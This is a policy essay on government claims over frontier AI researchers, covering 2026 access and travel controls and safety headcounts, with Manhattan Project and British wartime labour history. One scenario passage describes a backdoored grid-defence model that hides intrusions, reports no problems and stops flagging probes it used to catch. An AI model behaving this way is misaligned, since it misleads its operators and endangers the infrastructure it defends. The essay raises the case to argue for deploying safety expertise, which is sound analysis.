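# State claims on frontier AI researchers during security crises

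## What a state can claim from an AI researcher

A state claim on an AI researcher is any legal or practical control that a government takes, for security reasons, over the researcher's labour, access to work or movement. Governments made such claims on physicists and engineers in the wars of the twentieth century, and in the 2020s they have begun to make them on the people who build advanced AI. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order was based on citizenship, and Anthropic reported no accusation against any of the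 staff it had to shut out. Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restored the foreign employees' access to Mythos 5 but kept the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Labour, access and movement

A claim on labour gives the government control over a researcher's working time. The government can call the researcher up for military service, assign them to a civilian job, or ban them from quitting their current one. The American examples so far are mild. In June 2026 the Army commissioned three more technology executives into Detachment 201, a unit of its Reserve, as Sampson reported in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (2026). Members of a reserve keep their civilian jobs, but the government can call on them. The Navy also wants a reserve of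 technology experts, Harper reported in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (2026). The White House has ordered work on a civilian version for AI.

In a claim on access, the state decides who may see or handle the work. The June order set access by nationality. The older tool is the security clearance, a government's permission for a person to see classified information, which the government can withdraw.

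A state can restrict a researcher's movement through exit control, which either requires the researcher to get permission to leave the country or bars them from leaving. Chinese agencies now require leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

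Governments use call-ups and exit controls to keep researchers they want, and access rules to exclude researchers they don't trust. A Chinese citizen working on a leading model in Hangzhou mostly has to worry about being unable to leave, while one doing similar work in San Francisco mostly has to worry about suddenly losing access. These claims can also conflict, because a government that bars foreign researchers from sensitive work has fewer experts to call up.

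### Frontier labs and safety work

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. A loose proxy for how many there are is the number of companies with a frontier safety framework, a document setting out the tests and precautions a developer plans to apply as its models grow more capable. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than double the number a year before, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

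Safety work is research and testing meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of it is alignment, the attempt to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves, ideally before its public release. Red-teamers attack the model on purpose, looking for prompts that get round its rules. Other staff build safeguards such as filters, monitoring and ways to shut a system down. Related skills include tracing tampered training data and protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

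Very few people work full time on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online count by organisation, estimates that there are about 600 full-time technical staff worldwide, plus 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. These are rough figures based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and then an intuitive guess. Several readers thought the figures for the lab teams looked too low, and one thought the total might be low by 50 to 100 per cent. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent.

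The two counts differ widely in places. The online count puts OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15 and Olson puts it at about 200, probably more because they differ on who qualifies than because of hiring. Even on generous assumptions, the world total is in the low thousands at most, and only a fraction of those people have worked with the newest models inside the companies that built them.

That scarcity is why governments want them in a crisis. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest statement of the case and concerns the United States. It found that frontier labs employed hundreds of people on alignment, safety and security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which one interviewee regarded as the government's leading group for assessing AI, had slightly over 20 staff. The government cannot close this gap quickly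 by hiring. Even its faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year, while the emergencies the paper considers would require outside experts within days or weeks. Many of those experts could not get a clearance at all because they are not US citizens.

### Four acts of refusal

Refusal here means a researcher's power to decline a task, resign, speak out, or take their skills to another employer or country. An engineer asked to remove a safeguard from a model might decline and keep the job. Another might quit, tell colleagues, legislators or the press about the request, or do the same work somewhere with different rules.

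A state claim that formally blocks one of a researcher's options, such as refusing a task, resigning, speaking out or leaving the country, tends to weaken the others. A manager has some reason to listen to an engineer who declines a task if the engineer could quit and quickly find another job. If the engineer cannot resign, the refusal becomes simple disobedience, which the manager can punish. Speaking out is also easier for someone who has another job or country to go to.

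The table shows the direct effect of each claim at full strength.

| Claim | Declining a task | Resigning | Speaking out | Moving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour:** binding call-up or assignment | Blocks | Blocks | Narrows | Blocks |
| **Access:** clearance or nationality rule | Leaves open | Leaves open | Blocks for secret material | Narrows |
| **Movement:** exit control | Leaves open | Leaves open | Narrows | Blocks another country, leaves another employer open |

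A purely voluntary scheme restricts its members very little, though much depends on what they sign when they join. Access rules leave researchers free to decline work or resign, but that freedom means little to someone the rules have already locked out, who has no task to turn down. Researchers who still have access face pressure because the government can withdraw their clearance. Those whose next job would need the same clearance have a reason to stay on good terms with the office that grants it. Exit control has a similar side effect on speech, since a person who will need permission for the next trip abroad may hesitate to criticise the people who give it.

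Much also depends on the employer. The June order went to Anthropic and not to its foreign staff, so the company decided how to respond. It complied the same day but said publicly that it disagreed.

### How a claim can redirect safety work

A government can redirect safety work by moving people to other tasks. Suppose it moves an evaluator from testing a lab's next model for signs of deception to hunting intruders in a military network. The lab then has to delay the model or release it with fewer tests. This can happen even if nobody is hostile to safety and the military network needs the help. The safety workforce is small enough that a modest call-up would matter. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, and a call-up of that size drawn entirely from the safety staff in Olson's count would take more than one in eight of them. The loss would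 affect labs most in an emergency involving their own models, which is also when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects employers to resist lending people.

A government can also leave researchers in their jobs and change which dangers count as "safety". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the classic aims of computer security. On the most natural reading, a model could meet all three aims and still deceive its users, because a model can deceive people without anyone having stolen it, altered it or knocked it offline. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy uses a similar phrase, "AI security talent", for people who work on both attacks and accidents, including misalignment. A research team that moved from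 the institute's definition to the White House's could keep its staff and budget but stop studying a good part of what it used to cover.

The memorandum does not settle whether that will happen, and parts of it suggest it won't. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research into reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by alignment. The order ties this research to "mission requirements", so the objectives will often be military, but those requirements also include constitutional protections.

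A new label does not prove that the work has changed. After the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name, its staff were still evaluating models, testing jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and looking for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on). Better evidence is what people work on after a definition changes, but outsiders have trouble getting it because headcounts can stay the same throughout. Researchers may also find redirection of this kind harder to refuse than a transfer, because a definition that narrows over several budget rounds may never give them a clear moment to object, as a transfer order does.

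### Bringing expertise to where it is needed

A claim can also put safety expertise where it will do the most good. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes seven crises that it considers plausible within two to five years. In one, a foreign adversary has just invaded a US ally, and several American grid operators have handed cyber defence to a purpose-built frontier model. Small unexplained fluctuations appear in the power flows, but the model reports no problems and stops flagging a type of probe that it used to catch. The operators suspect a backdoor but cannot find one, and if they switch the model off, they lose their automated defence during an attack.

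Responders would have to study the model's past decisions for signs of manipulation, probe its internals for the trigger, work out whether other systems have the same flaw, and design a manual override without interrupting service. Ordinary security staff would struggle with this work, and safety researchers at frontier labs have the most relevant experience. If they continue their usual work that week because no official has the means to bring them in, overall safety suffers, even if the labs' testing stays on schedule.

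The argument also applies more broadly. If only 3.4 per cent of the staff at four leading labs work on safety, most of the technical talent that a government might call up is doing something else. A state that moved capability engineers to testing and containment would increase the amount of safety work. Public money can have a similar effect without a call-up. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, has planned a programme called AI Forge to give university researchers access to frontier-scale models and computing. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do) and robustness against attack, and it aims to move people and ideas between universities, frontier labs and government. There is also a safety case for access rules. Another of the institute's scenarios begins with hackers stealing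 the weights of a model that is good at biological design, and limiting how many people have access gives hackers fewer ways to reach the weights.

These arguments establish a need for expertise, but not a need for compulsion. The institute itself proposes a reserve of experts whom the government has vetted in advance, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists, and none of its six recommendations would draft anyone. Compulsion is harder to judge in an emergency when too few experts volunteer or their employers will not release them. A short, narrow order to help contain a runaway system would then be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

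Even so, preventing experts from leaving might make them less useful to the government. In another of the institute's scenarios, a military warning system has begun to raise false alarms, and the experts' most valuable contribution may be to tell senior officers that the system they rely on is wrong. Experts who cannot quit may be slower to say so.

The discussion of each case below therefore covers what happened, or could happen, to safety work and how much of the researcher's ability to refuse remained. A claim might improve safety work while leaving the researcher almost no way to refuse, or leave the researcher entirely free to refuse while safety work declines.

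## The Manhattan Project and American scientists, 1940 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and appointed General Leslie Groves to lead it. Its uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and its reactor physicists worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapon laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Advocates of a "Manhattan Project" for AI usually say little about how the original recruited and kept its staff.

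The Manhattan Project's contractors employed about 120,000 people at the peak, according to a personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project. Most built or operated plants. Physicists, chemists and laboratory technicians were far fewer and just as hard to recruit. Congress never gave the government power to assign civilian scientists to the bomb, so officials relied on a voluntary list, contracts, and a military draft that could reach most young men who left.

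### The National Roster

In the summer of 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, the government began to list people with scientific and technical training. Science News' *Great Roster of Scientists and Experts Now in Making* (1940) described the plan that August. Staff of the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel sent out questionnaires, largely through professional societies, and transferred the answers to punched cards that a machine could sort by speciality. The Roster, directed by Leonard Carmichael, a psychologist and the president of Tufts College, grew to several hundred thousand names. An organisation chart from his office, now online as *The National Roster* (2021), gives the Roster's purpose as supplying the federal government "with facts to meet its needs".

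A chemist who registered with the Roster could still turn down every job that came of it. The Roster became more useful to the Army once the draft was running, because it helped the Army find chemists who were already privates in training camps. Recruiters searched it for these men and also asked colleges which of their graduates the Army had drafted, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Senior scientists instead worked for universities and companies under government contracts, and they could bargain over both pay and status. The Manhattan District thought many of their salary demands unjustified but met them because it could not build the bomb without these scientists. The Army also wanted the senior staff of Los Alamos in uniform. Seidel recounts in *Scientists in uniform* that Robert Bacher, who went on to head experimental physics there, refused. His letter accepting the job also served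 as his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became a military one, which it never did.

### Deferments and the cost of quitting

According to Wellerstein (2012) in *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)*, conscription began in 1940 and brought in 11 million men, about 200,000 a month at its peak. Local draft boards decided whom to draft. A board could grant a man an occupational deferment, which temporarily kept him a civilian, if his work mattered to the war and nobody could replace him. His employer normally made the case for the deferment.

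This was awkward for a project whose existence was secret. Officials wrote to draft boards in cryptic terms, and some boards suspected the men of dodging the draft. One letter to a Selective Service director in Missouri identified the man as a "cyclotron engineer" at the Metallurgical Laboratory. Wellerstein points out that anyone with all the letters could have worked out which specialists an atomic bomb required and where they were.

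In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, an associate director at Chicago, proposed a second ground for deferment. Even junior assistants knew roughly what the laboratory was trying to do, so the enemy might learn it by capturing one of them at the front. Hilberry did not want the laboratory to become a refuge from military service, and thought many of its staff ran risks as great as those of combat. Unlike the usual case for deferment, which depended on a man's skills, this argument would still apply when his work was no longer needed, because he would still know what the laboratory was doing.

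According to Wellerstein, the deferment problem seems to have gone away in October 1942, when Groves in effect authorised automatic deferments for the project. It returned in late 1943, when the boards began to draft fathers and men with occupational deferments, and Oppenheimer predicted disaster. In February 1944 the War Department also forbade deferments for men under 22 who worked for the Army or its contractors. By Seidel's count, the project had processed more than 60,000 deferment actions by the end of the war. One physicist could account for several of these, because a deferment usually ran for six months.

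A 25-year-old chemist at Chicago who wanted to leave in January 1945 could legally resign, but his employer would then no longer support his draft deferment. Draft boards were already ending the deferments of men under 26 who moved from essential to non-essential work, and *The Charlotte News* reported that month that an order extending the rule to men between 26 and 38 was expected. If he quit while the project still needed him, it could also refuse him a certificate of availability. Without one, according to the Manhattan District history, he could not get work for 60 days. He might then be drafted into the Army, which often sent scientists it had drafted to the laboratory at Los Alamos.

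The government did not have to forbid resignations. A young man who left could lose his draft deferment, which depended on a letter from his employer. Nobody knows how many people stayed for this reason, since a man who kept quiet to protect his deferment is unlikely to have written that down. The pressure fell on young men, because women and older scientists could leave without fear of the draft.

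### The Special Engineer Detachment

In May 1943 the Army created the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained soldiers assigned to the bomb project instead of to combat. The detachment let the project draw on the many useful people the Army had already drafted, and keep civilian staff whom it could not always protect from the draft without telling a draft board what they were doing. After the War Department's ruling on men under 22, some young scientists at Los Alamos were drafted and then sent back to the laboratory as soldiers.

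The Manhattan District puts the detachment's first authorised strength at 334 enlisted men, while Seidel gives 675. Los Alamos had about 475 members by the end of 1943 and 1,823 by 1945, when 42 per cent of the laboratory's workforce wore uniform. Oak Ridge had more than 1,200 by September 1945, according to a history from Y-12, one of its uranium plants. Spivey (2025) writes in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* that about 29 per cent of the detachment held college degrees, so it supplied far more technicians and machinists than physicists.

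These soldiers worked beside civilians with similar training but lived under different rules. They could not bring their families to Los Alamos, and their first commander would not let the laboratory hire their wives. They had to get up at dawn for drill after working late into the night, and by all accounts they drilled badly.

George Kistiakowsky, the civilian chemist in charge of explosives, raised the soldiers' complaints with Groves during a car ride to Albuquerque. Groves replied that Army matters were none of a civilian's business. Kistiakowsky threatened to resign, and before he did, the Army gave the detachment a new commander. The soldiers could not resign, and their conditions improved because a civilian had threatened to. This suggests that a project loses a way to get complaints resolved when it puts everyone under orders.

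From June 1944 the Manhattan District could also transfer up to 563 of its soldiers to the Enlisted Reserve Corps and place them in special jobs as civilians who remained under military control. It kept track of soldiers who had left the project so that no later posting would put them where the enemy might capture them, a risk that had worried Hilberry in 1942.

The detachment was a success for a government short of technicians. It quickly moved skilled men to work that used their skills, and for most of them the alternative was far more dangerous. This is the strongest argument for compulsion in this history, but it depends on the draft, because a posting to Los Alamos was a favour only because the Army could otherwise have sent the same man to France.

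### The failure of civilian labour conscription

In his *State of the Union Message to Congress*, Roosevelt (1944) asked for a more direct power, a national service law that would prevent strikes and make almost every able-bodied adult available for war production or other essential work. He had hesitated for three years, and he wanted the law only if Congress also taxed excess profits and held down the cost of living, so that the government would not be taking labour alone. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had such laws, and he believed their mere existence had made wide use of compulsion unnecessary, but Congress did not act on his request.

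In his *Annual Message to Congress (1945)*, Roosevelt again asked for a national service law while American troops were fighting the Battle of the Bulge. He argued that it would put the right numbers of workers in the right places, prove to soldiers that the country was making a total effort, and end enemy hopes of a negotiated peace. He told workers that "the Lord hates a quitter". As a first step, he asked for power over the four million men the draft had classed as unfit for service.

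The May-Bailey bill that followed was narrower than the law Roosevelt wanted. It would have let local draft boards move men aged 18 to 45 into essential industries and keep them there, according to TIME's *Manpower A Congress Unconvinced*. The boards could have ordered a scientist of that age to stay in his job, whereas before he had only risked losing a deferment. Roosevelt (1945), in *Letter on National Service Legislation*, urged the House committee not to delay over details. Military leaders said the Army and Navy would need 900,000 new men by the end of June, according to the History News Network's *Was Dwindling US Army Manpower a Factor in the Atom Bombing*. Many would have to come from war industry, where others would have to replace them.

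The House passed the bill, but in the Senate an unusual alliance of the National Association of Manufacturers, the Chamber of Commerce, the two big union federations and the main farm groups opposed it. TIME's *Manpower So Many Voices* described how the Military Affairs Committee blocked it with a weaker bill. The public was more supportive. A Gallup poll in the same article found 53 per cent for a labour draft and 39 per cent for voluntary methods. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, protested that the law compelled young men to risk their lives but had never organised the workers who supplied them.

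The Senate then passed the milder measure. Under it, displaced workers would have to take jobs that the War Manpower Commission approved or remain unemployed. The Charlotte Labor Journal (1945) described this as severe but far better than the House bill's choice of "work or jail". *Man Power Bill Defeated by Decisive Vote of 46 to 29* (1945), in the same paper, reports that the Senate rejected a compromise with the House in early April. Senator Donnell of Missouri cited testimony from managers and unions that voluntary methods would produce more weapons, and objected to giving one man so much power. Senator Johnson of Colorado, an original sponsor, changed sides when James F. Byrnes resigned as director of war mobilisation, saying it was a poor time "to freeze other people to their jobs".

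Good news from the front and a congressional committee's report of surplus labour at the Norfolk Navy Yard had also weakened the case for conscripting civilian labour. Congressmen were getting letters about bad management, including one from a worker who had spent two weeks on a two-day job. The war ended that summer, so nobody learned whether the shortages Stimson feared would have become serious. The government had needed no new law to draft men as soldiers and lend them to a laboratory, but the vote shows how hard it was to pass civilian labour conscription in the United States, even in a declared war and with majority support in the polls.

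### Dissent at the Metallurgical Laboratory

Groves compartmentalised the project, meaning that people should know only what their own jobs required. *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes secrecy as an important reason for handing the bomb project to the Army. Groves was right that spies were interested in the work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, as did David Greenglass and Theodore Hall, who both served in the Special Engineer Detachment.

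The rule against discussing work with other departments also made it harder to raise objections, because someone who knew only one part of the project could not easily judge the purpose of the whole. Los Alamos was less strict than most sites because Oppenheimer had insisted on a regular colloquium for the scientific staff. But the most organised dissent came from Chicago, where the main work on reactors was largely finished by early 1945 and scientists had time to think about what came next.

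James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, had joined the laboratory on the understanding that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the top of government. In June 1945 he chaired the seven-member committee that wrote the Franck Report. The report argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly for long, because the basic science was no secret and other countries could find uranium. Only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race, it argued, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries.

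Franck took the report to Washington but could not get a meeting with Stimson. Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the Chicago work, left it at Stimson's office with a covering note, in which he wrote that the report had failed to mention that forgoing military use might prolong the war and cost lives. A few days later Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the four scientists who advised the government's committee on the bomb, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck had negotiated a right to be heard before he joined, which was more than most scientists had, but it secured only the delivery of his report.

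Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, also made his own appeals. He had helped to start the American effort in 1939 by drafting Albert Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. In May 1945 he went to South Carolina to argue his case to Byrnes, whose resignation had helped to sink the labour bill, but failed to persuade him. In July he wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Metallurgical Laboratory signed it, including Szilard. He also sent an early version to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, but Teller did not circulate it after Oppenheimer objected.

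Szilard gave the petition to Compton in a sealed envelope. On 24 July Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District from Oak Ridge. Nichols forwarded it to Groves, whose messenger took it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference in Germany and then sailed home, never saw the petition. An American crew bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard asked to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it as secret, and it stayed secret for more than a decade.

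Delivering Szilard's petition faster probably would not have mattered. The order to use the bomb went out on 25 July, and Truman's advisers had already considered and rejected a demonstration. Not every scientist agreed with the petition, either. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46 per cent preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan, with the target unspecified, followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 15 per cent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective. The petition's route is still troubling, because each man who handled the envelope belonged to the organisation that Szilard was trying to restrain, and he could not lawfully bypass them.

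In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter for Stimson to sign, asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Hungary was at war with the United States, and Szilard did not become an American citizen until 1943. Stimson refused to sign. Army counterintelligence instead followed Szilard, who argued his views openly, and found no spying. By 1943 it had agents in Chicago, Los Alamos and elsewhere, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*, but it did not notice that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were spies.

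### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He had begun working on the bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, told him that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

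Rotblat published his own account four decades later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. When he asked to leave, Chadwick showed him an intelligence file that accused him of planning to return to Britain, join the air force and parachute into Poland to take the secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat pointed out that parts of it were invented. He got permission to leave on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. The agreed explanation was his real worry about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box containing his notes and correspondence disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

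Parts of this account rest on Rotblat's memory alone, including a remark by Groves, over dinner in March 1944, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The terms of Rotblat's departure still fit how Groves treated dissent elsewhere. Rotblat could resign, but he could not share his reasons with the colleagues they might have persuaded, most of whom had also joined because they feared a German bomb. His departure therefore prompted no argument within the project.

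Conscription played no part in Rotblat's decision to resign. He was a foreigner on a British mission and had a post waiting in Liverpool. The other best-known dissenters, Franck and Szilard, were 62 and 47 in the summer of 1945. In practice, an American draft board could not have drafted any of the three. Many younger scientists also signed Szilard's petition, so age does not fully explain who dissented, but resigning was much easier for Rotblat than for a 24-year-old American with a deferment.

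### Safety calculations in secret

The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that compartmentalisation hindered accident prevention at Oak Ridge. Workers there were handling uranium in solution without knowing that water slows neutrons, which lets a far smaller amount of enriched uranium start a chain reaction. They risked causing a lethal burst of radiation. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with instructions to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the material behaved. The officer in charge gave way after a few minutes' thought, and the engineers redesigned the process.

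Feynman met the same problem among the soldiers who ran calculating machines for him at Los Alamos. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain, they began to work nights and invent better methods, according to Feynman's recollection in Seidel. He may have embellished the story, and there was no control group, but both episodes support the same conclusion.

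The project's best-known safety question was whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Teller raised it in the summer of 1942, at a small gathering of theorists Oppenheimer had organized in Berkeley, California. An atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, and so on around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross the country and tell Compton in person.

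Hans Bethe, who had worked out the nuclear reactions that power the stars, soon found that Teller's first calculation had left out important losses of energy. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. In simplified form it compares the rate at which hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation:

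gain = ½ n² ⟨σv⟩ Q

loss = C Z³ n² √T

In these equations, n is the number of nuclei in a given volume, and Q is the energy from each fusion, about 17 million electronvolts. ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at temperature T, C is a constant, and Z is the electric charge of the nucleus. Density appears as n² in both lines and cancels out, so the outcome depends on temperature. Nitrogen has a charge of 7, so its Z³ is 343, compared with 1 for hydrogen, and hot nitrogen therefore radiates energy away very fast. The fire can spread only if gain exceeds loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate about as high as they thought possible. Loss still exceeded gain at every temperature they considered.

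"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) is less conclusive in its last paragraph than popular accounts suggest. It says that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and it recommends further work. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. The report wrote up and extended wartime calculations, and the physicists at Los Alamos had already satisfied themselves that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere before the first test in July 1945. On the eve of that test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would. This annoyed Groves, who was thinking of the soldiers within earshot who could not tell how serious Fermi was.

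Only people inside the project could check the calculation. This probably did not change the answer, because the project had hired most of the people able to check it, and Bethe was as well qualified as anyone. A public review in 1942 would also have told Germany what the Americans were building. But secrecy meant that the critics were all colleagues with the same goal, and that the government kept the full argument from other scientists for decades. Such a group can miss things. Their successors who designed the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

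### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Most of these scientists did not formally work for the government. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract, and the University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory. But the government was the only customer, owned the product and decided what staff could say about it, so in practice it was their employer. A frontier lab, by contrast, sells its own models to millions of customers. Anthropic could publicly disagree when the US government ordered it to cut off its foreign staff in June 2026, but Szilard had no employer who would do that for him. Still, a private employer offers only partial protection. Contractors requested the deferments that kept their own staff out of the Army, and a company that depends on government goodwill may give a worried employee little help.

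The United States was in a declared war and had a functioning military draft, without which a job-linked deferment would have been worthless. The nearest counterpart for an American lab's staff today is the work visa. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or another legal way to stay, so the consequences of quitting again depend on an employer's paperwork. In 1944 this pressure fell on young American men, whereas now it falls on foreigners. Most of the wartime controls lapsed within a couple of years of Japan's surrender, but a security crisis over AI might have no end date.

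Manhattan Project scientists believed they were in what Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, calls a "desperate race with Germany". They could not check this for themselves, and when evidence emerged that there was no such race, only Rotblat left because of it. AI researchers are better placed in one respect, because they can test a rival's released models, though not its unreleased ones.

The bomb also had only one use, so a physicist at Los Alamos who objected to destroying a city could only object to the whole project. The same AI model can write software, tutor a child or help choose military targets. A researcher can therefore refuse to work on one contract and stay in the job, a choice Rotblat did not have. But there may be no equivalent of July 1945, a moment when everyone can see the decision coming and sign a petition.

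The comparison is weakest for safety work. Bethe and Teller had to work out only once whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, because the answer would stay the same. Evaluators have to test each new AI model, often without a theory of what to look for, and they need continued access to the model and the people who trained it. Groves's secrecy rules endangered workers at Oak Ridge by keeping them from learning that water slows neutrons and so reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction, which Feynman could explain in an afternoon. If an AI lab separated its evaluators from its developers in the same way, it might not know which facts the evaluators lacked.

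## Scientists held to war work in Britain and the Soviet Union

When Congress refused in 1945 to hold civilians to their jobs, the Soviet Union had been doing so since 1940 and Britain since 1941. Both countries had also developed ways to find scientists and assign them where the government wanted them.

### Henry Moseley and the reserved occupations

Henry Moseley was one of the best experimental physicists in Britain when he volunteered for the army in the First World War. He had used X-rays to show that an element's atomic number, which fixes its place in the periodic table, has a physical basis. He was shot dead at Gallipoli, Turkey, on 10 August 1915, aged 27. His mentor, Ernest Rutherford, had tried to get him moved to war research, according to the University of Manchester's *Henry Gwyn Jeffreys Moseley*. The Museum of the History of Science's *100 years later* (2015) quotes Rutherford's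 complaint that the military was too "inelastic" to use scientists "except as combatants in the firing line".

*Henry Moseley killed at Gallipoli* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the British government changed its rules on combat service after Moseley's death, but offers no evidence that he was the reason. *Manpower* (Parker, 1957), the official history of Britain's wartime labour policy, traces the change to a 1922 committee that warned against wasting specialists again, and then to a 1934 letter from a Cambridge scientist. Officials approved a full scheme for young science graduates only in July 1939. Parker's account of these discussions does not mention Moseley. People remember his death because he had already made his name. The war killed more than a fifth of the boys from his school, according to *The Dual Legacies of Henry Moseley* (Science History Institute), and nobody knows how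 many of those killed would have become scientists.

Moseley had volunteered, so keeping men like him at home meant turning away willing recruits, which the Schedule of Reserved Occupations allowed the government to do. The Schedule set an age for each skilled occupation it listed, and the forces would not take men of that age or older for ordinary service. Unlike the American deferments, which were granted to individuals, it covered whole occupations. The War Office complained that the Schedule left the Territorial Army, the part-time reserve, with too few potential recruits. In April 1939 the government temporarily removed many occupations from the list, which added 630,000 potential recruits.

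Scientists and engineers had their own list, the Central Register, which began with people who volunteered after the Munich crisis of 1938. The labour officials who ran it knew how to classify skilled factory workers but not physicists. They also forgot to ask about salaries, so they could not tell a manager earning £500 a year from one earning £5,000. In July 1940 the Ministry of Labour and National Service ordered chemists, physicists and quantity surveyors to apply for enrolment by the 26th (*To all Chemists, Physicists and Quantity Surveyors*, 1940). A similar order covered engineers. By 1944 more than 135,000 people in these professions had registered, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1944).

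Registration did not oblige anyone to change jobs, and nearly all the scientists on the Register already had work. The Register's technical officers visited firms to persuade employers to release people. They also interviewed science students before they graduated, explained their liability for military service, and provisionally allocated them to the forces, government or industry. If persuasion failed, the Minister of Labour could direct civilians to particular jobs under a regulation of May 1940. Officials issued about 1.1 million directions during the war, most to building workers. Parker thinks the power mattered chiefly as a threat.

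Neither the Register nor the threat could increase the number of trained experts. An adviser warned in the autumn of 1939 that Britain would run short of radio engineers, but the ministry did nothing. By the summer of 1940 the development of radar had made the shortage acute, and the government had to pay for students to train at universities.

### The Essential Work Order

In March 1941 Ernest Bevin, Britain's Minister of Labour, made the Essential Work Order. It applied to any employer that his ministry registered as doing essential work. Workers there could not leave without official permission, and employers needed the same permission to dismiss them for anything other than serious misconduct.

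A metallurgist who wanted to leave a registered aircraft factory had to apply in writing to a National Service officer, a ministry official who was supposed to answer within a week. If the officer refused, the metallurgist had two weeks to ask for a hearing by a Local Appeal Board, made up of an employers' representative, a workers' representative and a chairman appointed by the minister. In most cases the board could only make a recommendation. Bevin told Parliament that officials accepted the great majority of these recommendations and never rejected one without special consideration at headquarters, according to Hansard's *Essential Work Orders Appeals*.

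In return, employers had to pay workers a guaranteed wage even when there was no work, and the ministry checked a firm's pay, conditions and welfare before registering it permanently. Parker, who wrote as an official historian, calls the Order perhaps the most effective and least resented compulsion that British civilians faced in the war. But in 1942 the government made it easier to prosecute workers for absence or persistent lateness, according to the Ministry of Labour Gazette (1942).

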